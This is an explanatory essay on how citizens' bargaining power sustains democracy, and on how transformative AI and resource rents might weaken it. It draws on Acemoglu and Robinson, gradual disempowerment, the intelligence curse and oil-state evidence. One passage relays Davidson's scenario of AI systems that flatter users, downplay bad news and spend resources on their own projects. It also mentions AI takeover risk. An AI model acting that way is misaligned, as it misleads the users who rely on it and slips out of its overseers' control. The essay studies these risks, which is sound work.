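# Protecting democratic institutions from corruption and economic capture before transformative AI

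## How citizens hold power over a government

In a democracy, citizens can make their rulers explain what they do, and can punish or remove them for it. This ability is called accountability. Elections are the most familiar way to exercise it, but governments have also listened to their people because they needed them to pay taxes, to run the farms, factories and offices that taxes depend on, and to fight. Some writers now argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove much of that need (for example, von Knebel, 2026, *Tearing at the Seams?*). The strength of this argument depends on where citizens' power came from. Political economists have a well-developed theory of its origins, and several rival theories.

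Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mainly by doing most of the work that people are now paid to do. An elite is the small group that controls most of a society's wealth, armed force or high office. This group is often the rich, but *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2006) treats white people as the elite of apartheid South Africa and the army as the elite of Argentina in some periods.

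Corruption is the use of public office for private gain. If a city's procurement officer takes $20,000 from a bus company to make sure it wins a contract, she has broken the law, and an auditor can detect the offence by finding the payment. Economic capture occurs when people with concentrated wealth steer public decisions to their own advantage, often by lawful means. For example, a country's bus makers might employ nearly all the engineers who understand brakes, lend a few of them to the transport ministry, and so write the brake standard that their own buses must meet. Nobody has taken a bribe, and an auditor could read every document in the ministry and find nothing to prosecute, though a loose standard may cost the public far more than $20,000.

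### Five ways to constrain a ruler

Voting is the least risky way for citizens to hold power over a government. It lets them dismiss a government without risking their wages or their lives, provided that officials count the ballots honestly, the losers leave office, and the army does not intervene.

People have power over a government that relies on taxes because it needs them to earn, declare their income and pay. This power grows in wartime. In the literature that von Knebel reviews, governments raised taxes to finance large armies, and taxpayers asked for the vote in return.

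Work gives citizens similar power because they can strike. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) attributes Sweden's suffrage reform of 1909 partly to a demonstration strike. Employers can also have reason to look after workers who never strike. One explanation for the spread of public schooling in the late nineteenth century is that owners of capital had come to depend on educated labour. However, von Knebel points out that the payoff was probably decades away and that any single factory owner would have seen little of it.

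Citizens also hold power because they staff the army and public offices and can refuse orders. Rulers depend on them to collect taxes and clear protesters from public squares. When Germany's old elite accepted democracy in 1918 and 1919, units of the German army were in revolt.

Mass revolt harms everyone more than any other means of holding power over a government, and it is the hardest to organise. Each rebel takes a personal risk for a gain that everyone shares, so most people have a reason to stay at home and hope that others go out. Even a large crowd usually fails if the army is willing to fire on it. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that real opportunities for revolt are rare and brief, and much of their theory follows from that.

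The vote is formal power, or de jure power, which law and the constitution assign. The other four means draw on actual power, or de facto power, which comes from wealth, force, organisation or other people's dependence, regardless of the law. In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson define de facto power more narrowly, as what a group can do to others by force. Their 2005 paper with the economist Simon Johnson, *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, adds that economic might typically brings more de facto power. The part of actual power most at issue with AI is bargaining power, which is what a group can obtain because others would lose if it refused to cooperate.

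Citizens' formal power can differ from their actual power. Argentina's constitution of 1853 gave all men the vote, but fraud was so common that Acemoglu and Robinson date real democracy there from the reforms of 1912. Before the First World War, German workers had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, but their parliament could not appoint ministers.

### Why an elite gives up power

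Most democracies arose when an existing elite extended the vote. It is puzzling that these elites didn't buy people off and keep their power instead, since they could expect a wider vote to bring them higher taxes and less say in government.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite extends the vote because its promises to redistribute money are not credible otherwise. A lost war or a bad harvest may make revolt a serious prospect for a time, and the elite will then promise a great deal. Once the threat passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the protesters can see this coming. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it gives decisions about future taxes to people who want the money spent. J. R. Stephens, a speaker for the Chartists (a British working-class movement for the vote), said in 1839 that universal suffrage was "a knife and fork question", a matter of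 coats, roofs and dinners. On this theory, he was right to ask for the vote instead of the goods themselves, because the vote would give workers a lasting say over taxes and spending.

The 2000 paper turns the argument into a game between a rich minority and a poor majority. In each period conditions favour revolt with probability q. If the poor revolt in a favourable period they always win, though the fighting destroys part of the country's capital. The rich move before them, and can do nothing, tax themselves for that period and hand over the proceeds, or extend the vote for good. With the vote, the poor majority sets the highest tax that the economy will bear and collects the transfer every period. Without it, they collect only when revolt threatens. Even if the rich pay the highest possible transfer at those times, the poor are worse off than under democracy by the value of everything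 they miss in the quiet periods:

β(1 − q)T / (1 − β)

T is the net transfer to a poor person in one period, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to next period's income relative to this period's. If q is 0.2, four-fifths of the expected future transfers never arrive. Below some threshold of q, no temporary payment can match what the poor would gain by revolting, so the elite extends the vote.

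People who can threaten revolt nearly all the time are less likely to get the vote, because the threat makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson offer this as a reason nineteenth-century Germany, with its powerful socialist party, got a welfare state before democracy. One country is weak evidence, but the reasoning also implies that people who expect their bargaining power to fade have a strong motive to turn it into law while they still have it.

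Acemoglu and Robinson give some reasons why a law giving citizens the vote might last. Parties and trade unions form around the vote and will fight to keep it, and an elected majority may gain more control of the army. But Argentina went back and forth between democracy and dictatorship for most of the twentieth century, so citizens who gain formal power are not guaranteed to keep it.

### A simplified version, with numbers

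For comparing cases, a much cruder version of the theory is enough. An elite concedes when

C < pL + D

C is what the elite loses by making the concession. The other side of the inequality is what it stands to lose by refusing, where p is the chance that a revolt succeeds, L is what the elite would then lose, and D is the output and revenue lost when people withdraw their cooperation. The inequality is a simplification, and neither the paper nor the book contains it in this form. In the 2000 paper, an attempted revolt always succeeds, so p has no counterpart. The inequality also leaves out whether promises will be kept over time.

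The figures below describe an invented country, in arbitrary units.

| Situation | C | p | L | D | Cost of refusing | The elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The elite needs its people | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 12 | 17 | concedes |
| It hardly needs them, and revolt is nearly hopeless | 10 | 0.02 | 50 | 2 | 3 | refuses |
| As above, but the elite is ten times richer | 10 | 0.02 | 500 | 2 | 12 | concedes |

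The constitution and people's wishes are the same in the top and middle rows. The elite stops conceding mainly because D falls. If only p had fallen, the elite would still concede, because it would lose 13 by refusing. A fall in D alone would reduce that loss to 7, and the elite would refuse. In this example, at least, people lose their power over the elite when the economy no longer depends on them, even if they are as able to revolt as before.

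The bottom row shows how growth can reverse the result again. The elite now has ten times as much to lose, but the concession costs the same as before, so it is a much smaller share of the elite's wealth. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. An additional dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so as incomes grow, losing elections and paying high taxes hurt the rich less, until blocking democracy would be worse for them than accepting it. In the transcript of GovAI's webinar *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, Boix puts American income per head at about $2,500 in 1870 and about $30,000 today, both in 1990 dollars, and argues that the difference gives governments options they did not have in the nineteenth century.

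There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, if voters ask for a fixed share of the elite's income rather than a fixed sum, C grows with the elite's wealth, and in the bottom row it would be 100 against 12. Boix's argument could still hold, but only if the value of additional wealth to the rich falls fast enough. Second, growth can make C small but not negative, so if p and D both fall to zero, the elite loses nothing by refusing, and even a trivial concession needs some motive other than fear of loss.

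Repression lowers p, but soldiers and police cost money, foreign governments may impose sanctions, as they did on South Africa in the 1980s, and a failed crackdown can bring on the revolution it was meant to stop. These drawbacks all count against refusing. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that disorder harms landowners less than owners of factories and skills, who rely on cooperation at work and in trade, and that land is easier to tax. A landed elite therefore faces a lower D and a higher C, and should be quicker to use force. Greater inequality raises both what the poor could win by revolting and what the rich would pay under democracy, so it can push the rich toward either conceding or refusing.

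An elite can also change C itself. General Pinochet's constitution in Chile over-represented conservative rural districts, which made the later return to elections less threatening to the right. After a transition, the rich can spend on lobbying, parties or private force to regain in practice the power they have formally lost. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, call one possible result "captured democracy", in which elections continue but the economic rules still favour the elite. This may partly explain why elites have sometimes lost less by conceding the vote than a simple theory of voting would suggest. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, found no uniform fall in inequality after countries democratised, and some evidence of a rise where land inequality was high.

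### Whom a ruler has to please

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out their selectorate theory at length. It assumes that rulers want to stay in office and serve whoever can keep them there. The selectorate is everyone with a formal part in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. A ruler who depends on a few dozen generals and party bosses can pay them privately, in contracts, licences or cash. If the ruler depends on millions of voters, each private payment would be tiny, so spending the money on roads, schools and public order wins more support. On this view, corruption is often how a ruler with few essential supporters pays them. Citizens may also keep their vote, and so stay in the selectorate, but drop out of the winning coalition if the ruler finds a way to hold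 office with fewer people's help.

### Other explanations of democracy

There is respectable historical evidence that fear of revolt led rulers to extend the vote. Britain's reform of 1832 followed years of riots, and Swedish conservatives gave way in November 1918 amid labour protests that they took for the start of a revolution. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites Aidt and Jensen (2014), who found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked indicators of revolutionary threat. Von Knebel is doubtful, and thinks that rulers' need for soldiers and war taxes explains more. Part of his evidence is that heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. This seems a weak test, because people can hold a general strike without weapons. If he is right about armies and taxes, citizens' usefulness to the state was even more important in winning them the vote.

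*Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) contrasts Acemoglu and Robinson with the older modernisation theory of Seymour Martin Lipset, who in 1959 linked democracy to economic development and treated prosperity as the cause. Boix adds the distribution of income. In his account, early factories relied on unskilled, low-paid labour, and inequality was so wide that their owners rejected full suffrage. The assembly line needed semi-skilled workers, whose rising wages reduced inequality enough for the rich to accept universal suffrage. In his data for 1900 to 2017, democracy is associated with both higher incomes and greater equality. A technology that made most workers redundant could therefore weaken democracy by increasing inequality, even if it did not change anyone's chances in a revolt.

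Elites may also have extended the vote because they came to find it unjust to rule people who had no vote. Acemoglu and Robinson object that educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine since early in the nineteenth century, while Germany and Sweden waited until the end of the First World War. They allow that changed values mattered more than fear in giving women the vote. Their objection about timing is fair, but it counts only against ideas as the sole cause, because ideas may also affect what a crowd demands and whether soldiers will fire on it. To the extent that beliefs secured these rights, the rights could outlast the usefulness of the people who hold them.

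Competition between elites could have a similar effect. A party may extend the vote hoping that new voters will be grateful, or a middle class may give workers the vote to gain allies against the aristocracy. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the British Conservatives lost the next election after passing the 1867 reform, and that most of the middle class did not want to be outvoted by the poor. But they accept that party rivalry shaped the terms of reform. Where elites stay divided and settle their disputes by election, each faction still needs voters to beat the others, whether or not it needs them as workers.

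## The argument that AI would weaken governments' need for citizens

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made an early version of this argument in 2021. He began by noting that democracy is historically unusual, since states have existed for about five thousand years and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Other trends, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece, have lasted as long and then reversed, so he thought the recent record alone gave little assurance that democracy would last.

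Garfinkel's more specific worry came from applying Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to automation. If machines did nearly all the work, an elite would lose nothing when people went on strike or refused conscription, and automated policing would make revolt much less threatening. Democracy would also cost the elite more. Many people might live on welfare payments while owners lived on their investments, so voters would have reason to demand much larger transfers. Owners would no longer benefit from public schools, because they would not need educated staff. In the earlier inequality, the cost of conceding would rise, while the chance of a successful revolt and the cost of lost cooperation would fall. Garfinkel said he would bet against democracy, but warned that theories of why it spread are very hard to confirm.

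*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond the motives of elites. The title refers to people slowly losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles in them. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. The paper suggests that this unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

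That influence can disappear without anyone plotting against the public. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human administrators and soldiers may fall behind a rival state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can then spend some of that profit on changing laws and public opinion in their favour.

The phrase "intelligence curse" comes from Luke Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* and describes what happens when powerful actors lose their incentives to invest in people because AI can do the work. It alludes to the resource curse, the disputed finding that states that live on natural resources tend to be less democratic, more corrupt or slower to grow. Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the idea in a 2025 series of essays, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, which applies it to companies as well as governments. A state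 now builds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and a company may offer paid family leave because it attracts better staff. These incentives weaken if the state and the company no longer need those people. The series also added a programme of reform, which was much less definite in the earlier works.

Von Knebel also asks why democracies survived once they existed. He finds that they had three advantages over dictatorships: faster economic growth, a better record in war, and better use of information. One study he cites found that GDP per head rose by about 20% after countries democratised. AI could erode all three advantages. Automated research might work equally well under a dictator, autonomous weapons would not need loyal soldiers, and a central planner could use AI to process the kind of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Democracies might therefore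 fall behind dictatorships even if no elite at home wanted to end them. But the evidence for these advantages is mixed, especially on innovation, and von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too young to provide much data.

Taken together, these works rest on four premises, which lead to a conclusion about when to reform.

### AI comes to do most paid work

Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do those other tasks too. So far, the labour market shows only hints of what they forecast.

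Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap could be the first stage of AI replacing workers, or employers may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping the staff they have. Neither would yet make a government noticeably less dependent on its workforce.

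Labour's share of income is a more direct measure of that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American GDP and say it has been stable for over a century. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes a declining share worldwide, which AI could push down further. But the argument requires a fall towards zero, and neither source reports a fall close to that large. The essay also notes that heavy investment in AI has added to American growth without showing that workers have become irrelevant.

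Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will exist differ widely. Drago gave a probability above 90% that it would exist within one to twenty years, defining it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a slower forecast, but for a demanding standard: AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

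In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine estimated that AI was almost seven years from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. They extrapolated from measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Seven years now looks too long, because METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated that the length of these tasks has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. But the measurements cover well-defined software tasks, and Drago and Laine expect it to take longer before AI can do vaguer work that depends on local knowledge.

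Which jobs AI replaces first also matters politically. If AI replaced lawyers and programmers years before electricians and nurses, the remaining workers could still bring the country to a halt by striking. A minority of workers could therefore keep considerable bargaining power even if machines did most paid work.

### Governments draw their revenue and force from AI instead of people

As AI produced more of the economy's output, governments would come to depend on taxing the profits of AI companies instead of wages. They would then have less reason to pay for education or to keep skilled people content. Citizens would still own some of those profits through shares and pension funds, but this would not give them the same power as being able to stop working, because a single shareholder's objection would not stop a data centre from running.

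Von Knebel reports that owners' ability to move their capital elsewhere has historically limited how much governments could tax, which made democracy less frightening to the rich. He doubts that AI would have this effect, because its assets may be as hard to move as an oil field. Ordinary citizens would have little influence whether or not the assets were easy to move. A few large owners would have great influence over government revenue if they were, and a government could tax the assets without anyone's consent if they were not.

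Drago and Laine hope for AI agents that each work for one person, earn that person an income and rely on the person's taste and judgement. The state would tax the person instead of the agent. The person's bargaining power would depend on whether the agent needed its owner. If it worked just as well without one, the owner would in effect be a shareholder.

Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to make governments less dependent on soldiers and police, who might turn against a ruler for mistreating their families. They also expect surveillance to let states break up protests before they grow. There is more evidence for the surveillance claim. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites an index from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance.

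Robot armies are more speculative. They would still need people for supply and maintenance, and von Knebel does not expect drones to replace soldiers entirely in the near term. He also says cheap autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state. That could make governments fear revolt again, though it would also arm terrorists.

Governments' need for citizens as a source of revenue and their need for citizens as soldiers may not decline at the same time. A state with an automated economy and a human army would still have to satisfy its soldiers, and many past governments have pleased the army and ignored everyone else.

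### Governments have been responsive largely because they depended on people

The historical evidence is respectable but disputed, since elites may also have conceded rights out of conviction or to win allies against each other. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats had to invest in education and the rule of law, and the countries became democracies after about two generations. This fits the premise, but huge street protests also helped bring free presidential elections to South Korea in 1987, and many of the protesters were students, who produce very little for the economy.

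Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. If governments looked after only the people whose labour they needed, pensioners ought to be among the worst-treated groups in any democracy, because they do little paid work and few of them could fight. Yet they vote in large numbers, and governments go to great lengths to please them. Britain's "triple lock", for example, raises the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%.

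One reply is that pensioners get much of their power from people who are still useful. Their children work and pay taxes, and would have to support them if pensions fell. Workers expect to retire themselves, so they would lose from a pension cut too. Pensioners also vote in the same elections as workers, and a government would find it hard to ignore their ballots while counting the workers' ballots honestly. Soldiers sent to clear a crowd of pensioners might have to act against their own grandparents.

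It is hard to know how much of pensioners' power depends on this support, because no country has pensioners but no workers. But their case rules out a crude version of the premise, in which each person's influence depends on their own usefulness, because families, parties and laws can spread bargaining power from people who have it to people who don't.

This makes a partly automated economy look safer than the argument implies. A million workers with unemployed parents, siblings and friends might protect several million other people. The workers would be less likely to do so if their jobs paid so well that they sided with the owners. If almost nobody worked, citizens would be like pensioners with no working relatives to rely on.

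### Formal rights do not last long without that dependence

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections and courts to continue, but to matter less, if the state no longer needs anything from its citizens. Voters would still choose politicians, but those politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. A government could also take away civil liberties more easily, because the people who lost them could do little to reduce its revenue.

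The claim that incentives eventually reshape institutions has some historical support. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* takes an example from work by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between ancient states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and power became centralised. Iron could arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. The example doesn't show how long such changes take, and Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia. The timescale matters to citizens because their rights might outlast their usefulness by ten years or by three hundred.

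Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks some people's formal power would last very well. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues do not show why everyone would lose influence without misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its users would reject. Even if human wages disappeared, income would go to the machines' human owners. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies could drive those wages down to little more than running costs, and governments could tax what was left at more than 50%.

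The leaders of powerful states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson thinks they could agree to limit any competition that endangered them all, because there might be only a few dozen of them and they would deal with each other repeatedly. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

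This objection is persuasive about owners and officials, but it offers little comfort to anyone else. Davidson accepts that a state that did not need its citizens' labour would lose its incentive to put their interests first. He thinks the likely outcome is a society controlled by a small number of people rather than by nobody. The law could in principle restrain those people, because they would be identifiable and would hold offices and property, but they would have good reason to resist.

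David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is less sure that owners would be safe. He pointed out to the interviewer Robert Wiblin that England's aristocrats owned the land but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson himself describes how something similar might happen with AI. In his scenario, perhaps 20 companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users and play down bad news. People who distrust these systems use them less and fall behind, while everyone else gradually accepts the AI spending resources on its own projects. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but much less convincing than the danger of a few people taking power.

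Another objection is that AI could make the elite so rich that supporting everyone else would cost them almost nothing. They might then keep everyone comfortable out of sympathy or to avoid trouble. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would reduce the harm, but reply that greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point, and that international tensions have risen sharply in recent years despite record wealth. Duvenaud adds in his interview with 80,000 Hours that the resources that supported one person might instead run millions of simulated beings, who could seem more deserving.

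People could also be comfortable without being able to hold their government accountable. If they lived on payments from the state, it would have economic power over them, and they would lose the economic power they once had over it. Duvenaud expects many citizens to become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay their group more would be the only way to get ahead. They would have plenty of time to organise but nothing to withhold if the government refused. Abundance is therefore a good reason to doubt that automation would bring mass poverty, but it gives little reason to expect that citizens would stay in charge.

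### Whether AI only magnifies democracy's existing problems

Persily (2024) takes a simpler view in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, arguing that AI makes good and bad actors alike better at pursuing the goals they have always had. A foreign intelligence service that lacks fluent speakers can use it to produce disinformation in a country's own language. A challenger with little money can use it to make advertisements and talk to voters online, and so compete with a rich incumbent. Persily judged that in the 2024 American election, panic over AI had been a bigger problem for democracy than AI-made images.

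On this view, democracies need the reforms they needed anyway. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, are more pessimistic. They warn that AI may worsen the existing concentration of wealth and power until only a facade of democracy is left, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a similar collapse of democratic institutions unlikely but serious enough to study.

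Persily's account fits the AI of the last few years better than the argument about dependence does. It is weaker as a long-term forecast because the actors it describes may not keep their current roles. An AI assistant can help a union organiser plan a better strike, but the strike won't help her if the factory no longer needs its workers. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* makes the related point that fake images and bots manipulate opinion but leave the balance of power much as it was. Both Persily's account and the argument about dependence give reasons to limit corruption and the political influence of wealth, but only the second implies a deadline for doing so.

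### Reform is easier before the change than after it

If the premises are right, citizens should seek stronger rights while governments and employers still need them. Drago and Laine add that political movements take time to build, so if people realised that full automation was coming and then lost their jobs within a single election cycle, they would have almost no chance to respond. Drago and Laine compare this with the "shock therapy" of Russia's rapid move to a market economy, when a few oligarchs gained enormous wealth and influence before ordinary people could adjust.

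Davidson would rather wait to address a gradual loss of influence. He thinks work on the risk of a coup or a takeover by AI is urgent because either could be impossible to reverse by the time anyone noticed it. A gradual loss would give people time to see what was going wrong, and better AI to help them fix it. In the extreme case where every human was losing power, everyone would have a very strong incentive to act.

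But Davidson considers that case unlikely. He thinks it more likely that owners and officials would keep their power, so the people best placed to fix the problem would benefit from it. Evidence on democratic decline also counts against waiting. Von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues, which found that only a fifth of democracies that began sliding towards autocracy avoided breakdown. Economic development made a slide less likely to begin, but did not protect countries once one had begun. These were ordinary political crises, and automation might move more slowly, but they suggest that recognising a problem is often not enough to stop it.

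Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the change would go so smoothly. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their scenario, each change tends to reinforce the next, but he expects conflict and organised resistance to slow some changes and reverse others, and thinks countries might take different paths. He suggests that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrived, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

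Jedlička's criticism is fair, and in one respect it strengthens the case for acting early, because people who protested before automation took their jobs could still go on strike. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop the process because the companies gaining from automation could use their wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. Resistance would then become harder each year it was delayed, and a movement that began too late might provoke a crackdown without winning anything.

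Legislators who act early may write rules for an economy that never develops. Better measurement would reduce that risk. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Avert, diffuse, democratise

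Drago and Laine come closer than most writers to offering a plan. They would first avert catastrophes, because they expect a frightened public to accept emergency powers that governments would not give back. They want governments to fund defences on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. These defences include monitoring sewage for new pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software. If these defences worked, there would be less reason to give one government or company control of all advanced AI.

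Diffusing AI means spreading both its use and its ownership. They want developers to build tools that make people better at their jobs instead of replacing them, and cheap models that a small business can adapt to its own knowledge. This would keep people useful for longer and give more of them time to acquire a stake in the new economy. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. However, the more widely powerful AI spreads, the stronger the defences against its misuse have to be.

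Drago and Laine recommend democratising institutions through campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and a more competent bureaucracy with less waste. They argue that a country will struggle to share the gains from AI if its leaders are easy to bribe or its legislature cannot pass laws. They also want courts and legislatures to work faster. A president whose staff used AI could issue and carry out orders in hours, while a court could take months to decide whether the first one was legal. By then, the executive might face no effective check.

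AI could help with some of this. For example, the series describes a possible public system that would automatically record which companies have lobbied for a bill and which changes they probably want. This could expose a lot of lawful influence that an ordinary corruption investigation would miss, if the companies left some trace of it. The other institutional proposals are brief. The series names campaign finance and anti-corruption law as priorities, but it doesn't explain what the new rules should contain or how to get them past the politicians and donors who benefit from the current ones.

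Drago and Laine also admit that, because of the intelligence curse, "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", which is why they put so much effort into keeping people economically useful. They accept that this can't last forever either, because AI will eventually outperform people at most work even when people have the best tools. Citizens would then have to rely on whatever property they had acquired, and on the same institutions that Drago and Laine do not trust to survive on their own.

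## Oil states and the effect of revenue that citizens do not pay

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than taxes on their citizens. Oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several of their neighbours. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, from the economic term "rent", which means income far above the cost of production. Oil is the best-studied source of such revenue. If governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, oil states should be less democratic than other countries with similar incomes.

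### How oil money can free a ruler

When a government can fund itself with oil, it can tax people lightly or not at all. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask where the money goes, and little to withhold if they dislike the answer. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) collected examples from specialists on the Middle East. Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. Laurie Brand found that in Jordan, which received large amounts of foreign aid and money from workers abroad, pressure for representation grew when both fell in the 1980s. John Waterbury, however, argued that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but hardly ever a demand for democracy.

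Rulers can also use oil money to buy support. They can offer government jobs, subsidies and contracts without first taking the money from somebody else, and Mexico's oil boom of the 1970s may have prolonged one-party rule in this way. Patronage can also stop opposition from forming. If the members of a business association all depend on state contracts, they will hesitate to criticise the state.

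People who still want democracy may face better-funded security forces. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. But spending on repression doesn't always keep a ruler in power. Iran's shah spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979. Oil workers had gone on strike a few months earlier and stopped most of the exports that paid his soldiers.

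In the earlier inequality, oil revenue lowers D, because the ruler loses less when taxpayers refuse to cooperate. Patronage and police lower p, the chance that a revolt succeeds.

### Whether oil keeps countries from becoming democratic

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP, scored democracy from 0 to 10, and controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He estimated that oil lowered the democracy score by 1.5 points in a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP. Exports of farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the proceeds go to them instead of the state.

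Oil did much more damage to democracy in poorer countries. Ross calculated that if a country of 20 million people discovered a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, it would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale within five years if its income per head was $800, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He saw no sign that large discoveries had made Norway, Britain or the United States less democratic.

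His evidence on how oil harms democracy was weaker. If low taxes explained the effect, controlling for taxes should have removed most of it, but the effect shrank by 17%. Government consumption accounted for 7% and military spending for 6%, so most of the association remained unexplained. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, which suggests that people react to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

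A more basic problem is that oil states may be undemocratic for reasons older than their oil. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time, so that lasting features such as religion or colonial history cannot produce the result. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used this method.

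Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo criticised the theory of a resource curse, which predicts that countries become less democratic as their income from natural resources rises. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) tested this prediction with a dataset they built going back to 1800. They looked separately at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Higher resource income went with less democracy in eight of them and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical tests on up to 163 countries also found no resource curse, and a few suggested a small benefit to democracy.

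Andersen and Ross (2014), using the same data, replied in *The big oil change* that a country's own history cannot show what would have happened without oil. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster, so oil may have held the oil states back.

Andersen and Ross also thought that two centuries of data concealed a change in who profited from oil. As late as 1949, only four countries produced oil worth more than $100 per head, and until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil weakens democracy by enriching governments,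 it should have had little effect before they gained this larger share.

The yearly chance that a country would become a democracy fits that account.

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers (over $100 per head) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the yearly odds seen after 1980, a country would have had a 56% chance of becoming democratic over 22 years without oil and a 29% chance with it. For countries producing more than $500 of oil per head, the yearly chance in that period was only 0.74%.

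The comparison in the table is crude because the later period includes the fall of communism, when many countries democratised for reasons that had little to do with oil. Andersen and Ross still found a negative effect after about 1980 in regressions that allowed for worldwide changes in each year and for the spread of democracy within regions. The size of the effect is uncertain. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They also say they lack the data to prove that nationalisation was the cause.

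There are exceptions too. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning argues that an elected government with oil can help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. If so, oil lowers both C, the elite's cost of conceding democracy, and the cost of refusing it, and the outcome depends on which falls further.

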